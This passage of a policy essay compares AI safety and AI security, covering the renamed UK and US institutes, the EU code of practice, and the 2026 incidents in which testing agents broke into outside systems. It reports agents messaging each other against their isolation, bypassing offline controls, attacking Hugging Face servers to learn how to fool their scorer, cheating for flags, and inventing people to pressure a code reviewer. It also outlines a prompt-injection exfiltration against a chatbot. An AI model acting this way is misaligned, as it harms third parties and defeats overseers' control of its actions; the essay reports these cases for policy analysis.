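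The AI Now Institute, an American research group, doubted that the new focus would improve security. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Heidy Khlaaf (2025), the group's chief AI scientist, noted that the British institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory at a time when big AI companies were bringing their models into national security work. She wrote that such models have weaknesses that are hard to patch, and that adversaries can extract sensitive training data from them. She feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear the models too early, and wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry. On the day the institute was renamed, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to explore the use of AI in public services. The partnership gives the government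 a reason to want good results from those tests, though it does not show that the tests are lenient.

The Center for AI Policy separately objected that every harm on the government's list has a perpetrator, so the list leaves out accidents such as an electricity grid failing because the AI running it malfunctions. The center compared looking only at misuse to checking who is flying an aeroplane but not whether the aeroplane is safe. The objection is sound for the press release, but it applies less to Kyle's speech and letter, and even less to the research that followed.

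### What the institute did next

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, divides the risks the institute studies into six areas, only three of which require someone who wants to do harm.

| Research area | Subject | Must someone intend harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | AI used in malicious cyber activity | Yes |
| Dual-use science | Misuse of AI that is very good at scientific tasks | Yes |
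| Criminal misuse | AI used to support other crimes | Yes |
| Autonomous systems | AI that escapes control or acts harmfully without real oversight | No |
| Societal resilience | Effects of widespread AI use on the economy and society | No |
| Human influence | AI that manipulates, deceives or subtly influences people | Not always |

The team working on autonomous systems borrowed methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, such as fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The team also built 50 tasks to test the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. In one task, a model has to do a legitimate job while copying out a model's parameters without being caught by another model that acts as judge.

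In choosing its subjects, the institute considers how severe and widespread a harm could be, whether the most advanced AI makes it much worse, and whether a government research body is best placed to find solutions. A biased scoring system in a benefits office might hurt thousands of people and still rank low, because it may rely on decades-old statistics, like many of the systems Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Because these criteria favour advanced AI, they would exclude much of what rights groups complain about even if the institute had kept its old name.

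Alignment research continued and attracted new money. The day after the agenda appeared, the AI Security Institute's alignment team wrote that no known technical safeguard would be reliable for systems beyond AGI. That summer the institute announced the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Part of the money comes from companies whose models the institute tests. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

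The government said at the time that a second round of grants would open in the summer. The AI Security Institute later told applicants on its website for *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

The institute also kept studying some social effects of AI. It examined whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, how they persuade people, and how the wording of a question affects how much they flatter the user. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, by the human-rights lawyer Mando Rachovitsa, argued that the British and American bodies now dealt only with security, and that the new agenda left little room for work on resilience and human influence. The institute's studies are evidence against part of this criticism.

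Her evidence about vocabulary is stronger. She found that the institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials and moved away from phrases such as "unequal outcomes". People can hold a bank responsible if its model treats two groups unequally, but it is less clear who is responsible when a society lacks resilience.

Kyle had said his department would handle bias, but in July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. The UK government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, assigns responsibility for equality, online safety and misinformation to other departments, but mentions neither the Fairness Innovation Challenge nor AI assurance. Officials may have continued both, but it was again unclear who would deal with bias, the question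 Birtwistle had raised.

### The American change of course

Politics and trade played a larger part in the American shift. Days before Kyle spoke in Munich, Vice President JD Vance addressed an international AI summit in Paris. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) quotes him criticising "hand-wringing about safety" and warning that restrictions would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. Vance also attacked the EU's laws on privacy and online services. Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit's closing statement. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security.

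Bias stayed on the American agenda in another sense, as Vance made avoiding "ideological bias" one of his four main points. Kyle did not want government scientists deciding what counts as bias, whereas President Trump issued an executive order against "woke AI". The White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the Commerce Department's guidance on managing AI risks. Kraus links these measures to a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy.

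In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). One of its new tasks was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so it now partly defends the companies whose models it tests. Rachovitsa writes that the government's standards agency also told scientists working with CAISI to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them.

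She also objects to the American emphasis on "demonstrable risks", because it implies that social and psychological harms are hypothetical even when researchers have documented them. EFF bases its programme on almost the same phrase but counts unfair automated decisions as a demonstrated harm. Which risks count as demonstrable therefore depends heavily on who decides which evidence to accept.

The renamed center continued to examine security risks. In July 2026, the center and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of the open-weight model Kimi K3, finding that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

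### The June order and the September accord

By 2026, Anthropic's Mythos and then an OpenAI model had shown that AI could find and exploit software vulnerabilities well enough to threaten government systems and critical infrastructure. This gave the White House a reason to take more interest in what AI companies released. Interviewed by Tews (2026) in *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier describes how the administration responded.

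An order expected in May would have given the government 90 days to test highly capable models before their general release, if companies agreed. Opponents argued that this was far too long, since about six models had come out during one recent 90-day period. Others feared losing ground to China. The order Trump signed on 2 June reduced the period to 30 days and kept participation voluntary. It did not specify whether these were calendar or business days, and 30 business days is about six weeks.

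For the government's own defences, the order directed federal agencies to look for vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. It relied on the cybersecurity agency CISA, which can issue binding instructions to other agencies. EFF's witness asked Congress for much the same work later that month. However, CISA had lost staff, and Frazier thought it was rehiring far too slowly.

The National Security Agency uses a classified process to decide which models the order covers. Frazier asked why the job had not gone to CAISI, which presumably knows more about AI. Secrecy may keep adversaries from learning which capabilities worry US officials, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether those officials treat all companies alike. Frazier was also concerned that participation might not stay voluntary in practice. A president could affect companies' business by praising those that submitted their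 models and publicly criticising those that did not.

The administration chose another voluntary measure after the summer's break-ins. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor may notice dangers that a company's managers have missed or ignored, but under a voluntary accord the government cannot penalize a company for disregarding the auditor. Binding duties would have to come from Congress or the states.

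### Britain's plans since October

On 12 October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced plans that went beyond testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the government would amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help protect organisations from AI-powered threats and from "loss-of-control" risks, which critics of the Bletchley summit had considered remote. The changes would include identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses. Officials would also work out how to contain AI agents that attack outside systems, as had happened in one of the institute's own tests.

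Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the government had only promised to consider or explore most of these measures, with no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She pointed out that a reporting duty might apply only to the victims, the operators of essential services. Developers could then keep near misses to themselves. Herbosch found a similar gap in the EU's reporting rules.

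The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 24 October the British government pledged an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The institute had been receiving £66 million a year, so the additional £120 million equals almost two years of its earlier budget.

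### Komaitis's warning about security

Konstantinos Komaitis, who spent almost ten years at the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, expects security to reach much further into digital policy. In *Cybersecurity Will Swallow Digital Policy in the AI Age* (2026), he argues that governments have often exaggerated security threats to justify controls on platforms and on the movement of data between countries. He thinks AI has made the threat real because attackers no longer rely as heavily on scarce human skill.

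Komaitis fears that governments will now see data, networks and AI models mainly as strategic weaknesses, restrict access to them and divide the internet into rival blocs. This could make everyone less secure. If a country cannot obtain the best defensive AI, criminals can take over its poorly protected computers and use them to attack hospitals elsewhere. He therefore wants shared standards, coordinated defence and open research.

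Events soon gave some support to his fear about restricted access. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* recounts reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was finished. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, but the institute wrote that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By 12 October it was testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Even a close ally with a leading test centre apparently depended on Washington's permission. The classified process for selecting models under the June order also fits Komaitis's account.

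In Whitehall, at least, security has not absorbed the rest of digital policy. Burnham gave online safety and misinformation to the department for culture and media rather than to a security department. The culture department also took over cybersecurity policy. Grace Carter of the software company Elastic told SC Media UK that she worried about whether AI and cyber policy could remain coordinated now that different parts of government were responsible for them.

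The timing also complicates Komaitis's explanation, because both governments renamed their institutes in 2025, before Mythos and the other cases he uses to show that the threat is real. Kyle did cite growing AI capabilities, but Kraus attributes the wider retreat from safety mainly to the Trump administration, competition with China, industry pressure and AI's commercial success. Kraus notes that France was already opposing EU rules for general-purpose models in late 2023. The threats of 2026 seem to have strengthened a shift that began largely for economic and political reasons.

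Governments have also kept cooperating. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* reports that Britain's institute agreed in May 2026 to share research with its Australian counterpart. In October Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that they had announced in 2024 under the title "Science of AI Safety" and now called an AI security partnership. But the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* provides for sensitive reports to pass through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Countries outside that alliance may need the warnings most, and excluding them could create the weak points Komaitis describes.

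His broader prediction, that security will absorb digital policy, would need different evidence, such as a government citing AI-assisted attacks as a reason to keep citizens' data within its borders or control what platforms publish. In Britain, security gained money and attention while ministers moved other digital issues elsewhere. Work on bias suffered more because it lost a clear place in government than because bias was redefined as a security threat.

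## Frameworks that cover both safety and security

Britain and the United States narrowed their AI institutes' work to security, leaving out bias. Some researchers think governments did not have to choose between the two. They argue that accidents, attacks and unfair decisions involving AI often have the same causes, and that a government that plans for only one of them will leave gaps in its defences against the others. Several academic papers make this case, and the European Union has included a version of it in its guidance for developers of advanced models.

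### How researchers tell safety from security

In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) define safety as protecting the outside world from an AI system, and security as protecting the system from people who want to damage or exploit it. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian is a safety failure, while a criminal who tampers with the car's training data breaches its security even if nobody gets hurt. Governments also use "AI security" to mean defence against attacks made with AI, which this definition of security doesn't cover.

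The two fields also measure risk differently. Safety engineers mostly deal with accidents, which happen at fairly stable rates, so they try to reduce the average harm over the inputs a system normally receives. Security engineers assume that an opponent will look for the worst possible input and keep using it, so they try to reduce the maximum harm over all the inputs an attacker could choose. A fault that ordinary users trigger once in a million attempts hardly affects the average, but an attacker who knows about it can trigger it every time.

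People who don't specify which measure they are using can misunderstand each other. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the harmful answers a chatbot would give to well-meaning users. A safety engineer would call it a success, but a security researcher who got round it in an afternoon would call it broken. Watermarks for synthetic media, which both the Future of Life Institute and its critics at DAIR called for in 2023, raise the same problem. They help people recognise AI-generated pictures when nobody is trying to hide their origin, but a determined forger can remove the watermarks. Qi and colleagues warn that lawmakers sometimes write rules suited to the first situation and expect them to work in the second.

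*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operation. It illustrates the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. To guard against noise on the line, Alice can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. If Bob repeats the calculation and gets a different number, he knows that something has changed. But an eavesdropper, Eve, can alter the message and calculate a new checksum. To guard against this, Alice needs a code that depends on a key known only to her and Bob.

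Some cases are harder to classify by intent. Qi and colleagues mention casual users who feed a chatbot hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's Tay. AI agents that break into a company's servers without instructions from anyone are harder still, because the company has been attacked but no person intended it.

Both papers nevertheless conclude that each field depends on the other. An attacker who takes over a car's controls can cause a crash, so the car's safety depends on its security. Security also depends on safety. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model with a design fault that makes it too trusting, and therefore easier for an outsider to trick.

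### A hospital chatbot that leaks records

Suppose a hospital's chatbot, which answers patients' questions and can look up their records, sends a patient's records to a stranger. The hospital tested the chatbot before launch, but how well it tested for this kind of leak depends on who did the testing.

A safety team would hold thousands of ordinary conversations with the chatbot and count its mistakes. It might find that the chatbot confuses patients who have the same name, or misses urgent symptoms when people write in a second language. Suppose, though, that the leak happens only after an odd string of text that ordinary patients type once in a million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including that string (1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01). At 500 conversations a day, the hospital could expect one accidental leak every five and a half years, but someone who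 has found the string can cause a leak in every conversation.

A security team would start with what an attacker might want and how he could get it. If the developer trained the model on real records, an attacker may be able to extract some of them word for word, as researchers have done with the training data of commercial chatbots. He could also hide instructions in a document that the chatbot will read, such as a referral letter. Qi and colleagues describe a demonstration in which hidden instructions made Amazon's business chatbot, Q, produce a link that, when clicked, sent the user's chat history to the attacker. The hospital's security team might therefore block links to outside addresses and give the chatbot access only to the logged-in patient's records, though neither precaution would help it recognise a heart attack.

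| Problem | Would ordinary-use tests find it? | Would attack tests find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot confuses two patients with the same name | Probably | Only by luck |
| It misses urgent symptoms described in a second language | Yes, if the test includes such patients | No |
| A hidden instruction makes it send records to an outsider | Very unlikely | Probably |
| It gives records to anyone who claims to be a nurse | Possibly | Probably |
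| The hospital uses patients' chats to ration treatment and allows no appeal | No | No |

The hospital needs both kinds of test, but the last row shows that even the two together are not enough. The chatbot in that row may be accurate and well protected, but the patients complain that nobody asked them and nobody will hear their objections. Those complaints are matters for privacy law and due process.

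Who pays for a leak can also depend on how it happened, even though the patient loses the same privacy either way. According to Qi and colleagues, an American court could hold a company liable if its model caused harm and it had installed no safeguards. If the company had followed best practice and an attacker got round its safeguards, the court might decide that the attacker, not the company, caused the harm. The industry also has no settled standard for resisting such attacks, so the company can argue that nobody knows what it should have done.

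Medical regulation provides evidence that people who think about safety can forget security. American makers of medical devices already had to follow a risk-management framework, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration found it necessary to issue separate guidance to make them consider cybersecurity. Congress added a legal requirement in 2022. Qi and colleagues found a similar imbalance in AI. The word "safety" appears 299 times in Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 model, while "security" appears five times, none of them in a discussion of AI security. Counting words is a crude method, but the medical case shows that including security under the word "safety" does not guarantee that people will address it.

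### Wider definitions of AI safety

The hospital example treats safety as preventing accidents, but many researchers and campaigners use the word mainly to mean preventing catastrophes. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) checked whether the research literature supports that usage. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They selected 383 of the 2,783 papers they found, choosing those whose stated aims included making AI safe, and sorted them by the risks they addressed.

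The largest of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's eight groups of papers dealt with noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that cause a model to make mistakes. Others covered attacks, inadequate monitoring, or agents that act dangerously while learning by trial and error. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety belongs to the same tradition as aviation and nuclear safety, and that presenting it as a campaign against extinction may put off people who would otherwise support it. They still consider existential risk important.

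Their method probably understates the amount of research on catastrophic risks. As they acknowledge, they left out most preprints, much of the AI companies' own research and the online forums where people discuss these risks most. They also searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", but not "secure", "fair" or "privacy". So although the review shows that research on the safety of existing systems is extensive, it gives little idea of how much work on rights could also count as safety research.

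In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that the term "AI safety" should cover any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. By this definition, a study of biased hiring software belongs to the field as much as a study of machines that resist being switched off.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the definition partly because the harms are connected. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained similar material. Filtering such data or studying a model's inner workings may help with both problems. A definition limited to future catastrophes would also force people who study existing models to show that their results will apply to quite different ones, which nobody can yet know. Those most likely to attempt this already believe in the catastrophe, so the narrower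 definition keeps other researchers out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams and governments to consult experts on both kinds of harm.

Even this definition leaves out part of what digital-rights groups want. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that questions of power and legitimacy do not fit easily into a field devoted to reducing harm, and that accountability is mainly about justice for people already harmed. A person wrongly denied benefits, for example, is owed an appeal even if it prevents no further harm, a point similar to AlgorithmWatch's objection to expected-value calculations. A government could therefore adopt the widest available definition of AI safety and still need a separate policy on rights.

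In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) apply a similar idea to governments in Africa. In their terms, "proximate" safety concerns present dangers such as disinformation, surveillance, biased algorithms and cybercrime, while "structural" safety concerns longer-term dangers such as concentrated power, weakened democratic oversight and advanced systems with harmful goals. They treat the two as complementary because neglecting one can worsen the other. If false recordings discredit elections, for example, a country has fewer means of resisting a company or politician who uses AI to gain power.

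Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union, along with the national AI strategies of 13 countries. All 13 strategies strongly emphasised economic development, while six gave safety a low priority. When governments did discuss safety, they nearly always meant proximate dangers. Structural dangers received little sustained attention, although Morocco said more than others about the risks of advanced AI. The sample is small, the ratings rest on the researchers' judgement, and governments may promise more in a strategy than their ministries can do. Still, these governments could have covered both kinds of risk in a single document and mostly did not, so calling two goals complementary does not ensure that governments will pursue both.

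### The EU's code of practice

The European Union has gone further than most governments in putting the two fields into one set of rules. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models on the market. In July 2025 the European Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they are meeting these duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the code, and following the code does not by itself prove that they have complied.

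A company that signs has to write a framework setting out how it will assess systemic risks, how much risk it will accept and what protections it will add as risks increase. It also has to estimate when it will build a model more dangerous than any it already has. It must make a full assessment before putting a model on the market and run lighter checks throughout the model's life. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again. It then sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The company has to review its framework at least once a year, and sooner if an incident or near miss suggests that its models are riskier than it thought.

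These duties rely on both kinds of evidence disputed elsewhere. EFF wants lawmakers to respond to demonstrated risks, and companies that follow the code must learn from incidents. They must also consider forecasts, and the chapter's preamble endorses the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. EFF's objection to forecasts is weaker here because a company's forecast about its own next model does not give officials a new power to block that model.

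ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the security duties cover the company's buildings and equipment as well as its models, and are meant to prevent theft and unauthorised access or release. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, lists further measures against network intruders and dishonest employees, along with protection for the parameters of unreleased models. The chapter thus treats model theft as a danger to the public as well as a commercial loss.

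The code also requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches. According to the law firm BCLP, they have five days to tell the AI Office about such a breach, or two days if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The chapter applies to companies that provide the most advanced models, so a hospital would not take on this duty simply by buying a chatbot that later leaked records. If thieves stole the underlying model, its developer would have to report the theft.

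What counts as serious is less clear. Herbosch found that the Act's definition of a serious incident lists kinds of damage, and an intruder who copies a model may not have caused any of them yet. *EU AI Act*, a briefing by another law firm, Latham & Watkins, includes the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves open. A cautious company would report the theft anyway, but one worried about its reputation might wait until someone used the stolen model.

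The code treats risks to fundamental rights less strictly. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also consider a wider set of risks to fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security and society as a whole. A company lists possible risks of these kinds, examines them and decides which are systemic, and only those go through the rest of the process.

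### Narrower laws in American states

American state laws have been narrower. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, mainly addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. New York's RAISE Act also targets mass casualties and very large financial losses.

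California's SB 53 covers security as well as safety by requiring large developers to explain how they protect the parameters of unreleased models. But a theft of parameters counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A company that signs the EU code may have to report the same theft within five days, even if no one has used the stolen model. California normally allows 15 days for a report, while New York allows 72 hours.

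Neither state law is designed for the hospital's biased or leaky chatbot, unless the consequences are enormous. Privacy and discrimination laws may still protect the patients. The states have combined accidents and attacks in one framework and left rights to other laws. A legislator who cares about both safety and rights could reasonably accept that arrangement, as long as the other laws exist and someone enforces them.

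### Whether broad frameworks avoid choosing

A government can use a framework that covers everything to avoid deciding what to do first. This is an old worry in the dispute. Qi and colleagues recall a discussion that the US National AI Advisory Committee convened about what the American institute should study. Some speakers worried about expanding the definition of AI safety, while others replied that the institute could not meet its safety objectives without a broader definition.

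Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that a definition should decide which projects may compete for money, and that the projects should then compete on how much harm they would prevent. Work on catastrophes would no longer get priority automatically. It would keep that priority only if it would prevent more harm than other projects, and they suspect that it often would not.

That is a good reason not to exclude anyone in advance, but it leaves the hardest question unanswered. In the earlier example, a government's choice between a cybersecurity programme and a catastrophe programme depended partly on the yearly chance of catastrophe. Officials would still have to estimate that chance under a wide definition that counted both programmes as AI safety. Someone who shares Christiano's fears and someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts could adopt the same definition and still set opposite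 budget priorities.

The choice is hardest for governments with little money. Iluobe and Selvan discuss the argument that AI safety is a luxury for countries that still lack reliable electricity, schools and clinics. They reply that disinformation and surveillance are already causing harm in Africa, and that dependence on foreign technology is growing and will be hard to reverse. They also note that large technology companies influence what governments treat as urgent. Their reply shows why a poor country should not ignore AI risks, but it does not settle which spending, such as a new clinic, the government should postpone to pay for an AI regulator.

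People who write broad frameworks do set priorities, though they may do it through definitions and thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the EU code's drafters recommend enlarging the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, which would mean about 7 to 20 officials per company. However, the AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The drafters cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass this threshold within a few years, and if 300 did, each official would have three to supervise.

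The drafters therefore urged the Commission to apply these duties only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. This choice of priorities is defensible for an office with 100 staff. It also tends to favour the concerns of people worried about catastrophe, because bias, surveillance and unfair decisions rarely require the newest model.

### Whether rights become the optional part

Civil-society groups objected to the treatment of rights before the code was finished. In March 2025, the Center for Democracy and Technology published a joint letter about the third draft (CDT, 2025). The draft placed fundamental rights among other risks "for potential consideration", and the groups complained that it mentioned rights only "on an informational basis". They argued that this departed from the first international scientific report on AI safety, which had accepted that general-purpose AI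 poses risks to fundamental rights.

The final version is somewhat stronger because companies now have to consider fundamental rights when they compile their list of risks. But a company can examine a rights risk and conclude that it is not systemic, whereas it cannot drop loss of control from the list. Guariglia gives the example of a language model that infers someone's connection to a mosque from purchased data. The developer of a new model could argue, perhaps correctly, that older models can do this too and the risk is therefore not specific to frontier AI, but that would not help the person under surveillance.

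Defenders of the code can reply that it was meant to work alongside other laws. The chapter covers models rather than the systems that hospitals, banks and police forces build from them, and its preamble says that other EU laws complement it. European data-protection law applies to a hospital that leaks records, regardless of the size of the AI model it uses. The AI Act also counts breaches of fundamental-rights obligations as serious incidents, so a developer may have to report one even if it had not listed that risk. Separate laws may also protect rights better, because a patient can more easily demand an explanation from the hospital that made a decision than from a model developer in another country.

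This reply is convincing about where rules on rights belong, but it depends on enforcement of the other laws, which human-rights advocates had identified in Just Security as the weak point. If data-protection authorities have too few staff to investigate hospitals, patients gain little from a preamble that refers to European law. For harms that do come from advanced models, the critics are largely right, because the code gives companies much more freedom to set aside a risk to rights than a risk of cyberattack.

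The AI Office could find out how companies use that freedom. Each company has to report which systemic risks it identified, so officials could count how many reports include a risk to fundamental rights and how many companies considered one and rejected it. If almost every company rejected such risks, the Commission could add the most serious ones to the list that companies must always assess, starting with those that advanced models make much worse, such as cheap surveillance of whole populations.

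## Whether the 2026 AI agent break-ins were ordinary security failures

The EU code lists cyberattacks and loss of control as separate risks. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers without being told to, which seemed to fit both categories. Many security specialists blamed a company that had skipped well-known precautions. Many AI safety researchers were more worried that the agents had pursued goals nobody had authorised. The explanation matters to legislators because a law requiring companies to isolate and monitor their tests might not make any model less inclined to attack.

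### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model involved was for internal research only and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had left off some of its product safeguards to measure what its models could do.

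Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks remained unsolved by any OpenAI model. On 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave each other messages, although OpenAI meant them to work in isolation. They then reached the internet and searched other companies' services for help with the test. On 11 and 12 July, they gained deep access to Hugging Face's systems, where they ran commands on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data.

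OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, which also studies the risks of advanced AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many had already obtained a flag by cheating but expected the scorer to check how they got it. OpenAI says its scorer made no such check, so attacking another company did not raise the agents' scores.

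The behaviour had begun two months earlier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* describes an agent that could not find a file on 12 May and left a note asking other agents to upload it. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the internet access that month. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but OpenAI let the run continue. On 4 July the agents' activity made an internal service fail. The company repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, before the people leading the response understood what the messages meant.

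Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came three days later, and on 20 July its staff connected the two.

### Incidents at Anthropic, AISI and Medicare

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had left an outside firm's test environment connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files.

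Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an incident in its own testing in *Incident Report* (2026). Seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge in a total of 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure the developer reviewing it, but the developer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and says it stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem.

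Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing body disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI.

The agents reached the internet in different ways. At OpenAI they bypassed the controls meant to keep them offline, and in Anthropic's tests the isolation was missing by mistake. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. A stronger sandbox is the obvious remedy for the first two cases, but in the third, AISI had trusted the agents to use their access only for the task.

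### The dispute between the two professions

Three months after the Hugging Face break-in, the *TIME* article *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026) described a clash over how to keep AI under control and who should decide whether it is safe.

Security specialists had plenty of evidence of neglect. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The security advisory firm IANS made a similar diagnosis in the title of *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", wording that makes the testers responsible for the attack. Specialists quoted by SecurityBrief UK recommended blocking agents' internet access by default,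 watching agents in real time and treating outside code as untrusted. One of them called standard security practice, done well, the strongest response, and EFF drew the same lesson for legislators.

People who work on AI safety attached more importance to what the agents had done. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told his staff to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident", according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). One of the three outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*, thought it illustrated two core beliefs behind AI safety, that models are unpredictable and that their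 risks grow with their capabilities.

Lovely asked how OpenAI had prompted the models, since agents told to show off their hacking skills might have taken the instruction too far. He added that the answer would not change his conclusion, but he dismissed the question too quickly. If a company had told its agents to use any means they liked, the incident would reveal much less about how they behave when given a limited task.

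The two professions have also had different customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Frontier* recalls that in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's letter warned about loss of control, many security people were more concerned with protecting AI laboratories and their models, and with the use of AI in attack and defence. *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, by a security consultant, says that most organisations had little interest in long-term safety but would pay for help with privacy, regulation and their reputations. The consultant found that these were often forms of the same problem. A bank that gives an AI assistant access only to the records it needs protects its customers' privacy and also limits the damage if the assistant exceeds its instructions.

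Some of the resentment is about who advises politicians. Rob T. Lee (2026), in *Secure What Is Already Here*, objected that when Geoffrey Hinton and others briefed US senators on the dangers of AI in September, nobody in the room represented cybersecurity, forensics or incident response. He wanted people with experience of investigating attacks to examine the catastrophic scenarios, and did not want senators to ignore them.

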